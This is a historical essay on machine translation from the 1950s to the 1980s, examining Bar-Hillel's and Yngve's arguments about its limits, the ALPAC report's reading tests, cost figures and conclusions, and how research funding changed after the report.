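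Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually objected to the fourth step, asking why the computer couldn't be given the knowledge it needs. He replied that it would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, which he called "utterly chimerical". The number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows there are eight chairs in a room also knows there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People don't store all these facts, but infer them when they need them. He allowed that a machine might conceivably do the same, but he knew of no serious proposal for how.

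This reply is the weakest part of the argument. If people can infer facts without storing them, the encyclopedia doesn't have to be infinite. The lack of any serious proposal in 1960 was a good reason to expect no fully automatic high quality translation (FAHQT) within a few years, but a much weaker reason to expect none ever. Bar-Hillel drew both conclusions. In the appendix that contains the pen example, he ruled out FAHQT for "the foreseeable future", but in the main paper he called the same argument an almost complete demonstration that it was unattainable "altogether". The stronger conclusion turned out to be wrong once programs could learn from very large amounts of text.

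The fifth step also supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. Bar-Hillel admitted he had "no idea" how often such sentences occur, and was ready to accept that a whole scientific article might contain none. If they were that rare, a chemist could have tolerated the errors. The pen example therefore shows why translation without an editor could not be fully reliable, but it does not explain why Dostert's looser forecast also failed. Bar-Hillel's remarks about more ordinary ambiguity are more useful for explaining that failure.

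### The 80% fallacy

Bar-Hillel estimated that the average sentence in a Russian scientific article had twenty words. He thought even the best methods would leave at least five or six of those words with several possible English translations, unless researchers accepted lower quality. He believed many of his colleagues underestimated the remaining problem because the raw numbers were so encouraging.

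If each of the twenty words has two renderings on average, the sentence as a whole can have a few tens of thousands, say 30,000. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three renderings each, 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81, possible sentences remain. Four words are still unsettled, but the program has eliminated 99.7 per cent of the possible sentences, which can make the work look nearly finished.

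A program can eliminate nearly all the wrong sentences and still leave almost half the uncertainty about which one is right. Uncertainty can be measured in bits, where one bit is the amount removed by answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one sentence out of 30,000 equally likely ones takes about 14.9 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 30,000), and picking one out of 81 takes about 6.3. So after the program has narrowed the choice to 81, about 43 per cent of the original uncertainty remains. Bar-Hillel did not make this calculation, and the percentage is only a rough guide because real renderings are not equally likely.

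If the program guessed each of the four remaining words correctly nine times out of ten, and the guesses were independent, it would get all four right in only 66 per cent of sentences (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A reader would therefore encounter at least one wrong word in about one sentence in three.

The calculation also treats each bit as equally hard to remove, which Bar-Hillel did not believe. He borrowed the term "80% fallacy" from an earlier paper on word counts to describe the assumption that the last 20 per cent of a job will take a quarter of the effort of the first 80. He expected the last 20 per cent to take "many, many times" the effort of the first 80, with a few per cent remaining out of reach for good. He argued that researchers had solved many problems quickly, but that these were the simplest ones. Early progress was therefore a bad guide to later progress. Neither he nor the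 optimists had measurements of effort to support their views.

Progress was also hard to judge because researchers disagreed on what counted as success. Once they realised that fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT) was out of reach, some groups aimed for smooth English that had, in the slogan of the time, a "95%" chance of being correct. Bar-Hillel thought this was worse than rough output that left the difficult choices open, because the reader would not know which 5% was wrong and the result would be low quality "in a misleading and soothing disguise".

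Oettinger described a widely publicised American system that would have seemed like an advance to anyone judging it by how its pages looked. Its designers gave most Russian words only one English equivalent, which made the output look much neater. When a major potential user tested it, readers were helpless wherever that equivalent was wrong. They had to find the original and ask a translator, which took more time and money than doing without the machine.

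### Yngve and Oettinger change their minds

Yngve's writings show how a careful researcher's expectations changed over eight years. Yngve (1955), in *Machines for the Translation of Languages*, called translating machines "inevitable", "maybe not next year, but certainly before very many years". He didn't expect them to translate poetry or fine prose, but he thought they could convey straightforward ideas well enough for most purposes. He based this on an argument about grammar. He thought most problems of word order and multiple meaning involve little words such as "to" and "on", each of which had twenty meanings in his dictionary. Many of those problems would be solved if a machine could work out the grammar of a sentence.

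Two years later, Yngve (1957), in *The Technical Feasibility of Translating Languages by Machine*, reported that nobody had yet written a program that could translate usefully, because there was still so much to learn about language. In a November 1963 talk, later published as *Implications of Mechanical Translation Research* (Yngve, 1964), he said that the work on grammar had gone fairly well, although he expected complete descriptions to take linguists many more years. The translations were still inadequate because the field had reached a "semantic barrier", and he said adequate translation would come only when a machine could "understand" what it was translating.

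He meant the word literally. If he saw something unusual while out walking with his wife, he said, he might need only one word to tell her what would take several paragraphs to explain to a stranger. Writers also leave out what they expect their readers to know, and a machine without that knowledge can't supply it. Bar-Hillel had made the same point with his pen example, but now it came from someone who had spent ten years trying to build a machine translation system and intended to continue.

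Yngve also said that the researchers' position was "almost exactly the reverse" of their original one. At first they had hoped to get the meaning across and had expected correct grammar and style to be too difficult. Now they thought they could manage the grammar and even some of the style, but were worried about the meaning. They had misjudged both which part of the problem was hard and how long it would take. A forecaster who is wrong about which part is hard will take progress on the easy part as a sign that the problem is nearly solved.

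In 1963, Oettinger agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's criticism and wrote that the outlook was "grim" for anyone who still hoped for fully automatic high-quality translation. He recommended more work on people and computers translating together, and thought the short-term answer for most practical purposes was to train more bilingual technical specialists. Both men led groups that depended on research grants, and neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulties.

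### Missing equipment and interested forecasters

The print reader that Dostert had expected very soon also failed to appear, and each later estimate put it further away. In August 1957 Erwin Reifler, who led the group at the University of Washington, said that a machine able to read a whole page at a glance would exist in about two years. In 1959 the best estimates Bar-Hillel knew of put a reliable print reader five years away. In 1963 Oettinger expected print readers to handle only very uniform material, such as ordinary typewriting, for the foreseeable future.

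Oettinger said that typing texts in by hand cost considerably more per word than running the computer, and that even the crudest machine output usually cost more than a human translation. Bar-Hillel reported that Harvard's word-by-word program on a UNIVAC II, a large commercial computer, worked four to six times as fast as an expert translator, but that the computer's time cost a hundred times as much as the translator's. These costs largely explain why machine translation didn't pay, but not why the translations were bad. A machine that could read print would have made input cheaper, but the same programs would still have had to translate the same ambiguous sentences.

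The people who made the boldest forecasts also stood to gain from them. Hutchins thinks that attracting money for research at Georgetown was probably much more important to Dostert than the demonstration's scientific results. The demonstration did bring in money, starting with a grant of about $400,000 over three years. IBM was renting out the computer used in the demonstration for $15,000 a month. Oettinger complained that "blatant press agentry" had marred the field from its beginning. Bar-Hillel made the milder point that researchers naturally tend to favour their own approaches and overestimate their achievements.

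Dostert may still have believed his own forecast. People without a system to sell could also be too hopeful. Bar-Hillel, who said he had never written a translation program, predicted in the same 1960 paper that translation centres using computers and human editors could be set up within "three to five years" if the groups pooled their efforts. His forecast was conditional and its goal was more modest than Dostert's, but he gave the same interval.

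### Causes to look for in other fields

Six features of this episode could also appear in another field. Records or writings from the time show some of them directly, while others are inferences made in hindsight. In several cases the records show that the feature existed, but its effect on the forecasts has to be inferred.

1. *The developers chose the test cases.* This is documented in the surviving sentences and dictionary codes. In another field, the thing to find out is whether outsiders chose the test, and whether the developers could have seen it beforehand.

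2. *There was no agreed measure of success.* The disagreement is documented, since researchers variously aimed for smooth English, rough but usable English and the standard of a qualified translator. It is an inference that a shared measure would have led to more cautious forecasts.

3. *Nobody had measured the difficulty that remained.* Bar-Hillel and Yngve both documented this, though only after several years of work. That Dostert judged the distance left from the easy problems already solved is an inference, because he never explained how he arrived at five years. This was probably the most damaging cause. With fair tests and a perfect print reader, the problem of meaning would still have been there in 1959.

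4. *The method did not scale.* It is documented that Georgetown dropped the 1954 coding within months of examining it. The explanation in terms of interfering codes and exceptions is a reconstruction from the published rules. A useful check elsewhere is whether performance has held up as the range of material has grown.

5. *The plan relied on equipment that did not exist.* This is documented for the print reader, and Bar-Hillel thought that computer memory had also fallen somewhat short of expectations. Its effect on cost is documented as well, but it had little to do with the quality of the translations.

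6. *The forecasters had a stake in the forecast.* The stake is documented in the grants and in IBM's publicity. Its influence on the dates people gave is an inference, and Bar-Hillel's own three to five years is a reason not to make too much of it.

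## What the ALPAC report measured and concluded

In October 1963 Leland Haworth, the director of the National Science Foundation, asked the National Academy of Sciences for a committee to advise the main sponsors of machine translation, which were his own agency, the Department of Defense and the CIA. The committee, ALPAC, first met in April 1964. The Academy published its report, *Language and Machines*, in November 1966, with 34 pages of argument and twenty appendices. The committee had set out to audit the field's promises, and it printed much of its data, so readers can check its work.

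John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee. The other members who served to the end were John Carroll, a psychologist at Harvard; Eric Hamp, a linguist at Chicago; Alan Perlis, a computer scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology; David Hays of RAND; and Anthony Oettinger, whose Harvard group had found so many readings of its own test sentences. Hutchins (1996) notes in *ALPAC* that Hays and Oettinger had both become disillusioned with MT research and given it up. They were the members best able to judge the field but also the most likely to have made up their minds already.

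The committee heard seventeen witnesses, including translators, officials, consultants and people from companies building MT systems. None worked at Georgetown at the time, although Paul Garvin, who had written the rules for the 1954 demonstration, appeared for his new employer, the Bunker-Ramo Corporation.

The members agreed at the outset that a government agency could justify paying for this research if the field was worth studying for its own sake and broadly relevant to the agency's mission, or if the research clearly promised to cut costs soon, improve performance or meet a practical need. They decided that most of the money had been spent for the second, practical reason, so they examined who needed translation, who supplied it, what it cost and how good it was.

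### The committee's test

ALPAC defined machine translation as going by algorithm from machine-readable text to "useful target text, without recourse to human translation or editing". By that definition, it said, "there has been no machine translation of general scientific text". The definition was looser than Bar-Hillel's criterion for FAHQT because the output only had to be useful. But it ruled out human editing, which excluded the largest service then running. At the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio, a staff of 43 used an IBM machine to translate Russian into about 100,000 words of English a day, and people corrected all of it before it went to readers.

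The committee's first evidence was what developers did. When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years of work, it had to add post-editing, which made the process slightly slower and more expensive than ordinary translation. Gilbert King of Itek, which was planning a commercial service, said his company would also post-edit. Garvin and J. C. R. Licklider of IBM said they would not advise their companies to open such a service. This is good evidence because people with systems to sell had good reason to skip the editing if customers would accept the output without it.

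### What readers could get from the output

The best-known numbers come from a reading test that the American Institutes for Research ran for the Air Force. *Comprehensibility of Machine-aided Translations of Russian Scientific Documents* (Orr and Small, 1967) describes the test, which used 37 Russian articles in physics, earth sciences and electrical engineering, each in three versions: human translation, raw machine output and post-edited machine output. Graduate students in each field answered multiple-choice questions with the text in front of them. Every student read some articles in each version, so a weak group of readers could not lower the scores for just one kind of translation.

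ALPAC reported that in physics, readers of raw machine translation were 10 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower than readers of human translation, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Readers of post-edited machine translation were 3 per cent less accurate and 11 per cent slower, and their comprehension was 13 per cent lower.

The 29 per cent figure combines the losses in accuracy and speed, and is not a further loss of comprehension. In the published physics results, readers answered 83.6 per cent of the questions correctly from human translations and 75.6 per cent from raw machine output. They got 7.47 answers right every ten minutes with the human translations and 5.30 with the machine output, which is 29 per cent fewer. Readers who keep 90 per cent of their accuracy and 79 per cent of their speed will get about 71 per cent as many right answers in the same time (0.90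 × 0.79).

The human translations were also unusually good, because specialists who read Russian had checked and corrected them. Orr and Small concluded that raw machine output was "surprisingly good" and well worth considering in the right circumstances. ALPAC used the same study to show how poor the output was. Either description fits the results, depending on whether the reader could get a careful human translation by waiting until next month or would otherwise have no translation.

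Carroll ran a second experiment for the committee, reported in *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966). He took 144 sentences from a Russian book on cybernetics, each in three human and three machine translations. Eighteen Harvard science students who knew no Russian rated the translations from 1 (hopelessly unintelligible) to 9 (perfectly clear), with 5 meaning that a reader could get the general idea "only after considerable study". The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73.

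The students saw the sentences one at a time and in random order, without the surrounding text that would help a physicist reading a whole article. Even so, some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human ones. The gap between the averages is wide enough to show that the human translations were better, but it doesn't show whether a specialist could have used the machine translations.

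An IBM study in the appendices counted the corrections that post-editors made to four machine-translated articles. In three of them, the largest group of corrections was to words given the wrong meaning or left with several possible meanings. There were 8 to 11 of these per 100 words, or about two in a twenty-word sentence. These corrections are evidence of Yngve's "semantic barrier."

### What it cost

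Most of the committee's prices came from a study of the Air Force service by the consulting firm Arthur D. Little. They are easy to misread because some leave out overhead and one is based on the number of English words instead of Russian words. The committee assumed that 1,000 words of Russian became 1,350 words of English in translation.

| Kind of translation | Price per 1,000 words, as reported | Price per 1,000 Russian words | Overhead |
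|---|---|---|---|
| Machine output with post-editing (Air Force) | $36 (Russian) | $36 | Left out |
| Human, in-house (Air Force) | $40 (Russian) | $40 | Left out |
| Human, on contract | $33 (Russian) | $33 | Included |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $16 (English) | $21.60 | Included |

The Joint Publications Research Service was a government office that sent work to specialists who translated part-time at home. The committee said the service could do the Air Force's translations "for less than half the price". That is true if $16 is compared with the Air Force's $36. But counted in Russian words, the service charged $21.60, which made it 40 per cent cheaper than the machine. Including overhead would raise the Air Force figure, so the real ratio may have been closer to the committee's, but nobody had measured it.

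It was also slower. An average document took 109 days to get through the Air Force system, while the Joint Publications Research Service promised fifty pages in fifteen days. The computer caused very little of this. Post-editing made up 31 per cent of the cost, and assembling the pages with their figures and equations another 40 per cent. Typing in the Russian was only 11 per cent, so the print reader that Dostert and Bar-Hillel had both waited for would have saved the Air Force little.

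Post-editing was expensive because it saved so little work. Carroll's colleagues on the committee had 23 translators translate one passage and post-edit another from the same book. The translators averaged 8.7 words a minute on both tasks. But the four fastest produced 34 per cent less when post-editing, while the four slowest produced 37 per cent more.

Raw output was much cheaper, at $7.63 per 1,000 Russian words, but it wasted readers' time. The committee worked out the trade-off with a formula:

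saving = cost of human translation − cost of machine output − (hourly pay × number of readers × extra hours each reader needs)

The ALPAC report priced human translation at $21.60 per 1,000 words and readers' time at $10 an hour. Based on Carroll's experiment, it assumed that raw machine output took twice as long to read, which added 0.08 hours per 1,000 words. Each reader therefore cost an extra 80 cents, and by the eighteenth reader this exceeded the $13.97 saved by not using a human translator. One agency normally made 175 copies of a translation, so the committee concluded that raw output would usually lose money.

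That result depends heavily on the doubled reading time, which came from students reading isolated sentences. In the physics test, readers of raw output needed only about 27 per cent more time. On that figure, each reader costs an extra 22 cents, and machine output stays cheaper until about the 64th reader. The figure probably understates the extra reading time, because the times in the physics test include answering questions. Machine output would still have cost more for a translation with 175 actual readers, but the committee had counted copies, not readers, and elsewhere in the report it worried about translations that nobody read.

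### Whether anyone needed more translation

In 1960 the House committee heard that translators were putting only 7 per cent of Russian scientific and technical writing into English. ALPAC replied that most of the rest wasn't worth translating. It found that all the Soviet literature for which there was "any obvious demand" was already being translated, and that no intelligence organisation was asking for more money for human translation.

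The committee also found no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The government employment office in Washington had about 500 translators registered and no requests for a full-time one. The committee wrote to 45 information centres that had earlier complained of a shortage. Of the 25 that gave clear replies, nine said the shortage had held them back. Seven of those nine blamed a lack of authorised posts, and only one blamed a lack of qualified people. The committee added that a scientist could learn to read Russian in his own field in 200 hours or less.

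The ALPAC report concluded that "there is no emergency in the field of translation." This is the strongest part of the audit because it tested an assumption that sponsors had repeated for a decade without checking. If human translators could easily double their output, sponsors could justify paying for a machine only if it was cheaper or faster.

However, the committee measured demand at the prices and delays of 1964. One federal programme supplied free translations, funded with foreign currency from sales of surplus crops, and received requests for five times as much as it could supply. The committee dismissed this, reasoning that people will always want more of anything free. But a computer that translated for almost nothing would have served the people making those requests. The committee's finding was sound for the agencies that had asked the question, but a poor guide to how much people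 would use very cheap translation.

### The samples of 1964 and 1954

To show what the funding had produced, the report printed parts of a Russian article on space biology as four different systems had recently translated it. The Bunker-Ramo system left the reader to choose between alternatives, as in "there is/there are/is/eat basis to hope". The Computer Concepts system left many Russian words untranslated, in capital letters. The Air Force system translated the cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". The Georgetown system, by then running at a European atomic research centre in Italy, listed "maritime piglets" among the laboratory animals where the Russian meant guinea pigs.

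The committee placed eleven sentences from the January 1954 demonstration below these samples, including "TNT is produced from coal". It pointed out that the 1954 sentences were more readable than the later samples, and called the early results "deceptively encouraging".

The systems produced worse English ten years after the 1954 demonstration because they now had to translate an article that their developers had not chosen. An official who saw the good English of 1954 could reasonably have expected it to improve over that time.

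The comparison is unfair as a measure of progress. The 1954 program could not have translated the biology article at all, while the later systems produced something a patient biologist could mostly follow. Hutchins adds that the Bunker-Ramo and Computer Concepts systems were still experimental prototypes, which the committee did not mention, and that nobody had updated their dictionaries for the article. A fair comparison would have run the old and new programs on the same unseen text.

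Pierce had planned the contrast by May 1965. The National Academy of Sciences' *Report of NAS-NRC Committee on Automatic Language Processing*, his draft from that month, contains the complete argument about deceptive early results, with blanks above it for the recent translations and the "good, early Georgetown results". The samples illustrated a conclusion he had reached by other means. The draft also defended the pioneers against an unnamed commentator who had called them "charlatans and crooks", a remark that the committee cut before publication.

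### Three conclusions

People often remember ALPAC as having found that machine translation was impossible. It reached three separate conclusions, and that was not one of them.

The ALPAC report found that useful machine translation of general scientific text did not exist in 1964 and 1965. The reading tests, the prices and the developers' reliance on post-editing all support this finding. A critic could dispute it only by arguing that unedited output was already useful to some people.

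It also found "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation. The evidence for this forecast was much weaker. The committee had measured several systems at about the same time, so its measurements could not show how fast they were improving. The forecast relied on the members' judgement and on Yngve, who wrote to Pierce that he was convinced fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, but that it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers could get the necessary knowledge. The committee conceded that no one could guarantee that the field would not "suddenly or at least quickly attain machine translation", though it thought this very unlikely. It gave no probability or number of years, so its forecast is as hard to score as Dostert's "may well be".

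Third, the committee recommended funding computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, without requiring it to be useful for translation. Pierce later recommended $2.5 to $3 million a year, spread over four or five centres. He wanted some of the work done on a large scale because "miniature models of language have proved seriously deceptive in the past".

The committee also wanted practical work on making human translation faster, cheaper and easier to evaluate. It was impressed by the West German armed forces' translation agency in Mannheim, where a computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each document. In a small trial there, translators using ordinary dictionaries took on average 66 per cent longer than those using the glossary, who also made a third fewer errors.

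ALPAC did not recommend abandoning research on language or experiments in translation, which it included under linguistics. It said that such work could not be justified by "any foreseeable improvement in practical translation", and that its attitude might have been different if there had been a pressing need. Anyone who cites the report today as proof that experts thought machine translation was impossible is misreading a judgement about value for money.

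### The objections

Machine translation researchers were furious, and Josselson (1971) collected their complaints in *Automatic Translation of Languages Since 1960*. Josselson ran the MT group at Wayne State University, and the harshest critic he quotes, Zbigniew Pankowicz, worked at an Air Force centre that had helped to pay for the research, so neither was neutral. Pankowicz accused the committee of hostility, factual errors, using obsolete data, giving distorted estimates of quality, speed and cost, concealing evidence favourable to machines, and leaving out the views of experts who disagreed.

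The appendices make it hard to accuse the committee of concealment, because they contain much of the best evidence against its own summary. In the main text, for example, the committee presents as firm the finding that experts judged the Joint Publications Research Service's translations to be better than the Air Force's. According to the appendix, seven judges ranked only five documents from each, the difference was not statistically significant, and the Air Force document they ranked lowest was a rough, entirely human translation.

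Pankowicz also thought the committee had condemned machine translation before examining it fully. Pierce's draft gives this a little support. It contains the main conclusions almost word for word and is dated eight weeks before the preliminary report on the reading test, so the test cannot have persuaded him. But Pierce wrote the draft after the last witness had appeared, and the committee corrected it where its data changed. For instance, post-editing took longer than translation according to the draft, but only as long according to the published report.

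Other critics said the evidence was out of date. James Titus, a commentator with no connection to the field, thought the committee's data were probably two years old by the time it published. He reported that a group of government research administrators, meeting two months later, denied there was a surplus of translators and said that five centres around the world were producing machine translation. The delay was real, since Pierce had signed the letter submitting the report in August 1965. The delay would matter a good deal if the output had improved sharply in the meantime, but the critics Josselson quotes gave no measurements showing that it had.

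Hutchins makes the more lasting objection, that the committee considered only what American officials and scientists needed from Russian, and ignored commerce, industry and languages other than Russian. A Soviet journal said at the time that the findings might suit the United States but not the Soviet Union. Friedrich Krollmann, who directed the Mannheim agency that ALPAC so admired, also doubted that they held for all kinds of translation and all future times. But the committee was advising three American agencies on their own spending, as they had asked, so its narrow scope is a fault only when someone applies its verdict to translation in general.

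The committee also paid little attention to people who liked unedited machine translations. It said it knew of two attempts to give them to analysts, and that both were unsatisfactory. But the Georgetown system was in use at the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and at the European atomic centre in Italy. The committee printed a sample of the Italian output but heard no witnesses from either place. Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, says that scientists at both places chose machine translation when they were also offered human translation.

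According to *Experimental Machine Translations* (1967), the scientists in Italy had asked for only about one article a week over three years, or roughly 150 in all. That demand shows that unedited output was useful to some specialists, but it is too small to show that the output was worth what the agencies had spent. Troike, who directed the Center for Applied Linguistics and wanted a new effort in machine translation, thought ALPAC's conclusion was "not strictly justified". He still considered the cut in funding "timely", because the existing programs had largely exhausted what the computers and linguistics of the day could offer.

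## What funders did after the report

Federal agencies had spent $19.8 million on machine translation research by 1965, according to a list of funders in an appendix to the ALPAC report, which the National Academy of Sciences printed. The Department of Defense gave $11.9 million of it, the National Science Foundation $6.6 million and the CIA $1.3 million. This list doesn't fit well with the usual account, in which the money stopped after ALPAC published its report.

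The total that people still quote as the price of the failure is only a rough guide. It leaves out $305,000 that the CIA sent to Georgetown through the Foundation, and it includes money that had little to do with translation. Hutchins points to $1.36 million for Zellig Harris's linguistics research at the University of Pennsylvania, and suspects that as much as two-thirds of the Air Force's grants paid for computer equipment. He thinks American MT research received about $12 million or $13 million.

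### Spending before the report

The Air Force supplied nearly half of the $19.8 million. Its spending rose from $400,000 in 1956 to $1.5 million in 1959, then fell to $561,000 in 1962, two years before ALPAC first met. It jumped to $2.0 million in 1964 and dropped back to $680,000 in 1965. The jump may have been for equipment, but the committee did not record what the Air Force bought.

Agencies other than the Air Force were spending more, so the Air Force's record alone would wrongly suggest that the government lost faith in about 1960. The appendix gives dates for the Foundation's and the CIA's grants, so they can be totaled by fiscal year (then July to June) from 1961. The figures are in thousands of dollars.

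| Fiscal year | Air Force | National Science Foundation | CIA | Army and Navy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 927 | 700 | 439 | 275 | 2,341 |
| 1962 | 561 | 1,060 | 438 | 185 | 2,244 |
| 1963 | 600 | 1,212 | 250 | 305 | 2,367 |
| 1964 | 2,045 | 1,707 | 0 | 380 | 4,132 |
| 1965 | 680 | 538 | 0 | 325 | 1,543 |

Total spending hardly changed between 1961 and 1963. This must have disappointed researchers, because in 1960 the agencies had planned to spend $3.2 million the following year.

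The fall in federal spending from 1964 to 1965 looks much worse than it was. In June 1964, the last month of the fiscal year, the Foundation made six grants worth about $1.3 million, and the recipients must have spent most of that money in the following year. Spending averaged $2.8 million a year over the two years, more than in any of the previous three. The table therefore shows no general retreat before ALPAC began work, although the Air Force and the CIA had each pulled back.

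### Which projects the report ended

Project closures suggest an earlier decline. Josselson cites National Science Foundation figures that count 12 groups in the United States and 48 worldwide working on machine translation in 1962. Together, Hutchins and *Machine Translation in North America* give closing dates for ten American projects.

| When the project closed or lost its funding | Projects |
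|---|---|
| Before 1966 | Washington and Michigan (1962), Georgetown and the National Bureau of Standards (1963), Harvard and Berkeley (1964) |
| 1966 or 1967 | IBM's research centre (1966), Bunker-Ramo (1967) |
| Later | Wayne State (1972), Texas (1975) |

Six of the ten projects had closed or lost their funding before the report came out. The report could have hastened the end of the IBM and Bunker-Ramo projects, but neither source says it did. Funders had already shifted to fewer, larger grants. The Foundation gave Harvard $14,150 in its first grant, in 1958, and $240,500 in its last, in 1964. Yngve, who is not in the table, moved his work from MIT to Chicago in 1965 with a grant of $294,000.

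The ALPAC report probably did most of its damage by preventing new projects from starting, which closing dates can't show. Hutchins (2014), in *The history of machine translation in a nutshell*, says that the report all but stopped American work on machine translation for more than ten years. Troike wrote in 1976 that it had led to the virtual elimination of government support. No yearly table of spending for 1967 to 1980 seems to exist, so nobody can say how many dollars the field lost because of the report. Most likely, sponsors had already dropped several of the leading projects for their own reasons, and the report then stopped them from starting again.

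### The work that went on

Some of the remaining funding came from the same sponsors as before. The Air Force's development centre in Rome, New York, paid the University of Texas to investigate whether fully automatic high quality translation was feasible after all. *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Lehmann and Stachowitz, 1971) reported the results. The engineer in charge for the Air Force was Zbigniew Pankowicz, ALPAC's harshest critic. The Navy continued to support Josselson's group at Wayne State.

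In March 1976 the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, a US government agency that translated foreign material, held a seminar in Virginia to find out what had become of machine translation. Hays and Mathias (1976) collected the papers in *FBIS Seminar on Machine Translation*. David Hays had sat on ALPAC and, according to Hirst (2013), later claimed to have dissented from its report, although Pierce had written in the covering letter that the whole committee shared its views.

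One of the projects at the seminar, William Wang's Chinese-to-English translation project at Berkeley, had begun in 1967, just after the report. Wang's group built a dictionary of about 80,000 entries and a grammar of about 4,000 rules. By 1973 the grammar had become so cumbersome that the group redesigned the system. The new version was still incomplete when the project's money ran out in 1975.

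Other backers had no connection with Russian science. The Mormon Church, which translated about 17,000 pages a year into more than fifty languages, was the main sponsor of a project at Brigham Young University with twelve full-time researchers. In 1978 the German company Siemens paid to revive the Texas project, which had closed three years earlier.

The Air Force also went on using machine translation. Peter Toma had left the Georgetown project in 1962 and founded Computer Concepts, whose output was among ALPAC's samples. Hutchins thinks the system behind that sample was a forerunner of Systran, which the Air Force installed in 1970. The Commission of the European Communities adopted Systran in 1976 to help translate its growing volume of documents. In the 1980s the Communities supported Eurotra, a multilingual research project.

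Météo translated Canada's public weather forecasts from English into French. The University of Montreal group that built it had spent more than six years on translating general texts, and John Chandioux, who led the Météo team, told the seminar that no general system would be available "for years to come". But weather forecasts use few words and short, simple sentences, so Météo needed only about 1,200 dictionary entries. It had run experimentally since December 1975, and its designers expected it to handle 30,000 words a day when full service began in May 1976. A human translator handled the sentences it could not analyse, fewer than one in five, and the rest went out without revision. The estimated cost, including the human work, was 3.5 cents a word, about a third of the price of human translation.

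ALPAC had found no emergency in translation. Hutchins says that from the mid-1970s the demand came from multilingual administrations and international trade in Europe, Canada and Japan, which ALPAC had not been asked to consider. The need had grown even in Washington. John Yeo of the Foreign Broadcast Information Service said that his agency was close to translating 100 million words a year, all of it by people, and that another agency had six filing cabinets of foreign documents and nobody to translate them.

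### The money for computational linguistics

Pierce wanted $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, slightly more than agencies had been spending on machine translation in the early 1960s. If the Foundation had paid the full amount, research on computers and language would have shifted from machine translation to computational linguistics without a cut in total funding.

There is no sign that the Foundation provided the money Pierce recommended for computational linguistics. He had written the recommendation because a reviewing committee at the Academy feared that people who read only the report would stop funding the field along with machine translation. Harvey Brooks, the committee's chairman, passed Pierce's figure on to the Academy's president in July 1966, but added that his members had not weighed it against the Foundation's other programmes.

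Ten years later, the Foundation was funding some related work. Sally Sedelow, who spoke at the 1976 seminar, ran its programme for research on getting machines to understand ordinary language. But Wallace Chafe, a linguist at Berkeley, told the same audience that computers had been unfashionable in linguistics, that the field lagged in handling large amounts of data, and that linguists considered machine translation "an impossible dream". This fell short of the large-scale, computer-based science of language that Pierce had described.

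### Distrust of speech recognition

Hutchins recalls that for years after ALPAC, interest in machine translation was "something to keep quiet about". As late as 1984, a computational linguistics conference held a panel on when to expect the next ALPAC report.

In 1969 Pierce criticized speech recognition research in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. His summary, reproduced by IEEE (2021), begins, "Speech recognition has glamor. Funds have been available. Results have been less glamorous." He thought general-purpose speech recognition was "far away" and special-purpose speech recognition was severely limited.

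Pierce's argument resembled Bar-Hillel's about the box in the pen. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), which takes its title from Pierce's letter, gives his example of a conversation on a noisy train. A native speaker of English can follow it, but a foreigner who speaks English fluently cannot, because listeners are always guessing at what they fail to hear. Pierce inferred that a general speech recogniser would need about as much intelligence and knowledge of English as a native speaker. He also complained that the research had produced no clear and certain knowledge, and called the work a deception and a waste of money.

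ALPAC had at least commissioned experiments and printed its data, whereas Pierce's letter gave only his own opinion. But Pierce was a senior figure at Bell Laboratories, and Furui says his view led the laboratories to stop researching speech recognition. They resumed the work several years later, when a researcher named Itakura came from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

It is not clear that machine translation's broken promises also made speech recognition lose funding. Pierce had certainly learned from ALPAC to distrust impressive demonstrations, but he gave separate reasons for doubting speech recognition. The US Defense Department's research agency paid for work on understanding speech during the 1970s despite his doubts. His letter did clear harm at one laboratory, but the evidence that it did so across the country is weaker.

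### Funding returns with shared tests

At the 1976 seminar, some speakers presented unedited output and others presented heavily edited output, and no one had clear measurements of the quality of either. Sedelow was struck by the number of isolated experiments that other researchers seemed unable to build on. Richard See, who had once chaired the government's committee on machine translation research, recommended that agencies fund carefully designed experiments comparing competing methods.

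About ten years later the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) adopted something very similar. Liberman, in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, says that the agency invented the method to get past roadblocks in machine translation and speech recognition. It had three parts:

1. The sponsor defines a common task and a formula for scoring it.
2. Every group receives the same body of data for developing its system.
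3. The groups enter an open competition, so that sponsors can compare their methods by score.

Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, restarted the funding on these terms in 1986, with a separate government standards institute running the tests. Some researchers disliked being tested so often, but for sponsors the method dealt with the main weakness of the 1954 demonstration, in which the developers had chosen the sentences themselves. They could now see whether scores were rising from one test to the next without relying on anyone's promise about the next five years.

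After the ALPAC report, ARPA funded speech research before machine translation. *Overview of the 1994 ARPA Human Language Technology Workshop* (Weinstein, 1994) describes that meeting as the seventh in a series that began in 1988 with workshops on speech and natural language. According to Hutchins, by the early 1990s, about 25 years after ALPAC, ARPA was also funding Pangloss, a machine translation project at three American universities.

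Liberman places the gap in American research funding for both fields between 1975 and 1986, and blames Pierce's report and letter for it. This is hard to accept as the whole explanation, since the gap would have opened nine years after the report and six after the letter.

### How much of the delay the cut caused

If a failed forecast angers sponsors enough that they stop paying, the technology will arrive later than it otherwise would have, and the forecast will look worse than it was. In that case, anyone who judges the early researchers by how long useful machine translation took is partly measuring how sponsors reacted to their promises.

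The loss of funding after the report can't excuse Dostert's own predicted dates, which fell in January 1957 and January 1959, while the Air Force's spending was still rising. His publicity had also helped bring money into the field. Overpromising may have brought machine translation more money before 1966 than it lost afterwards, but nobody can check this without figures for the later years.

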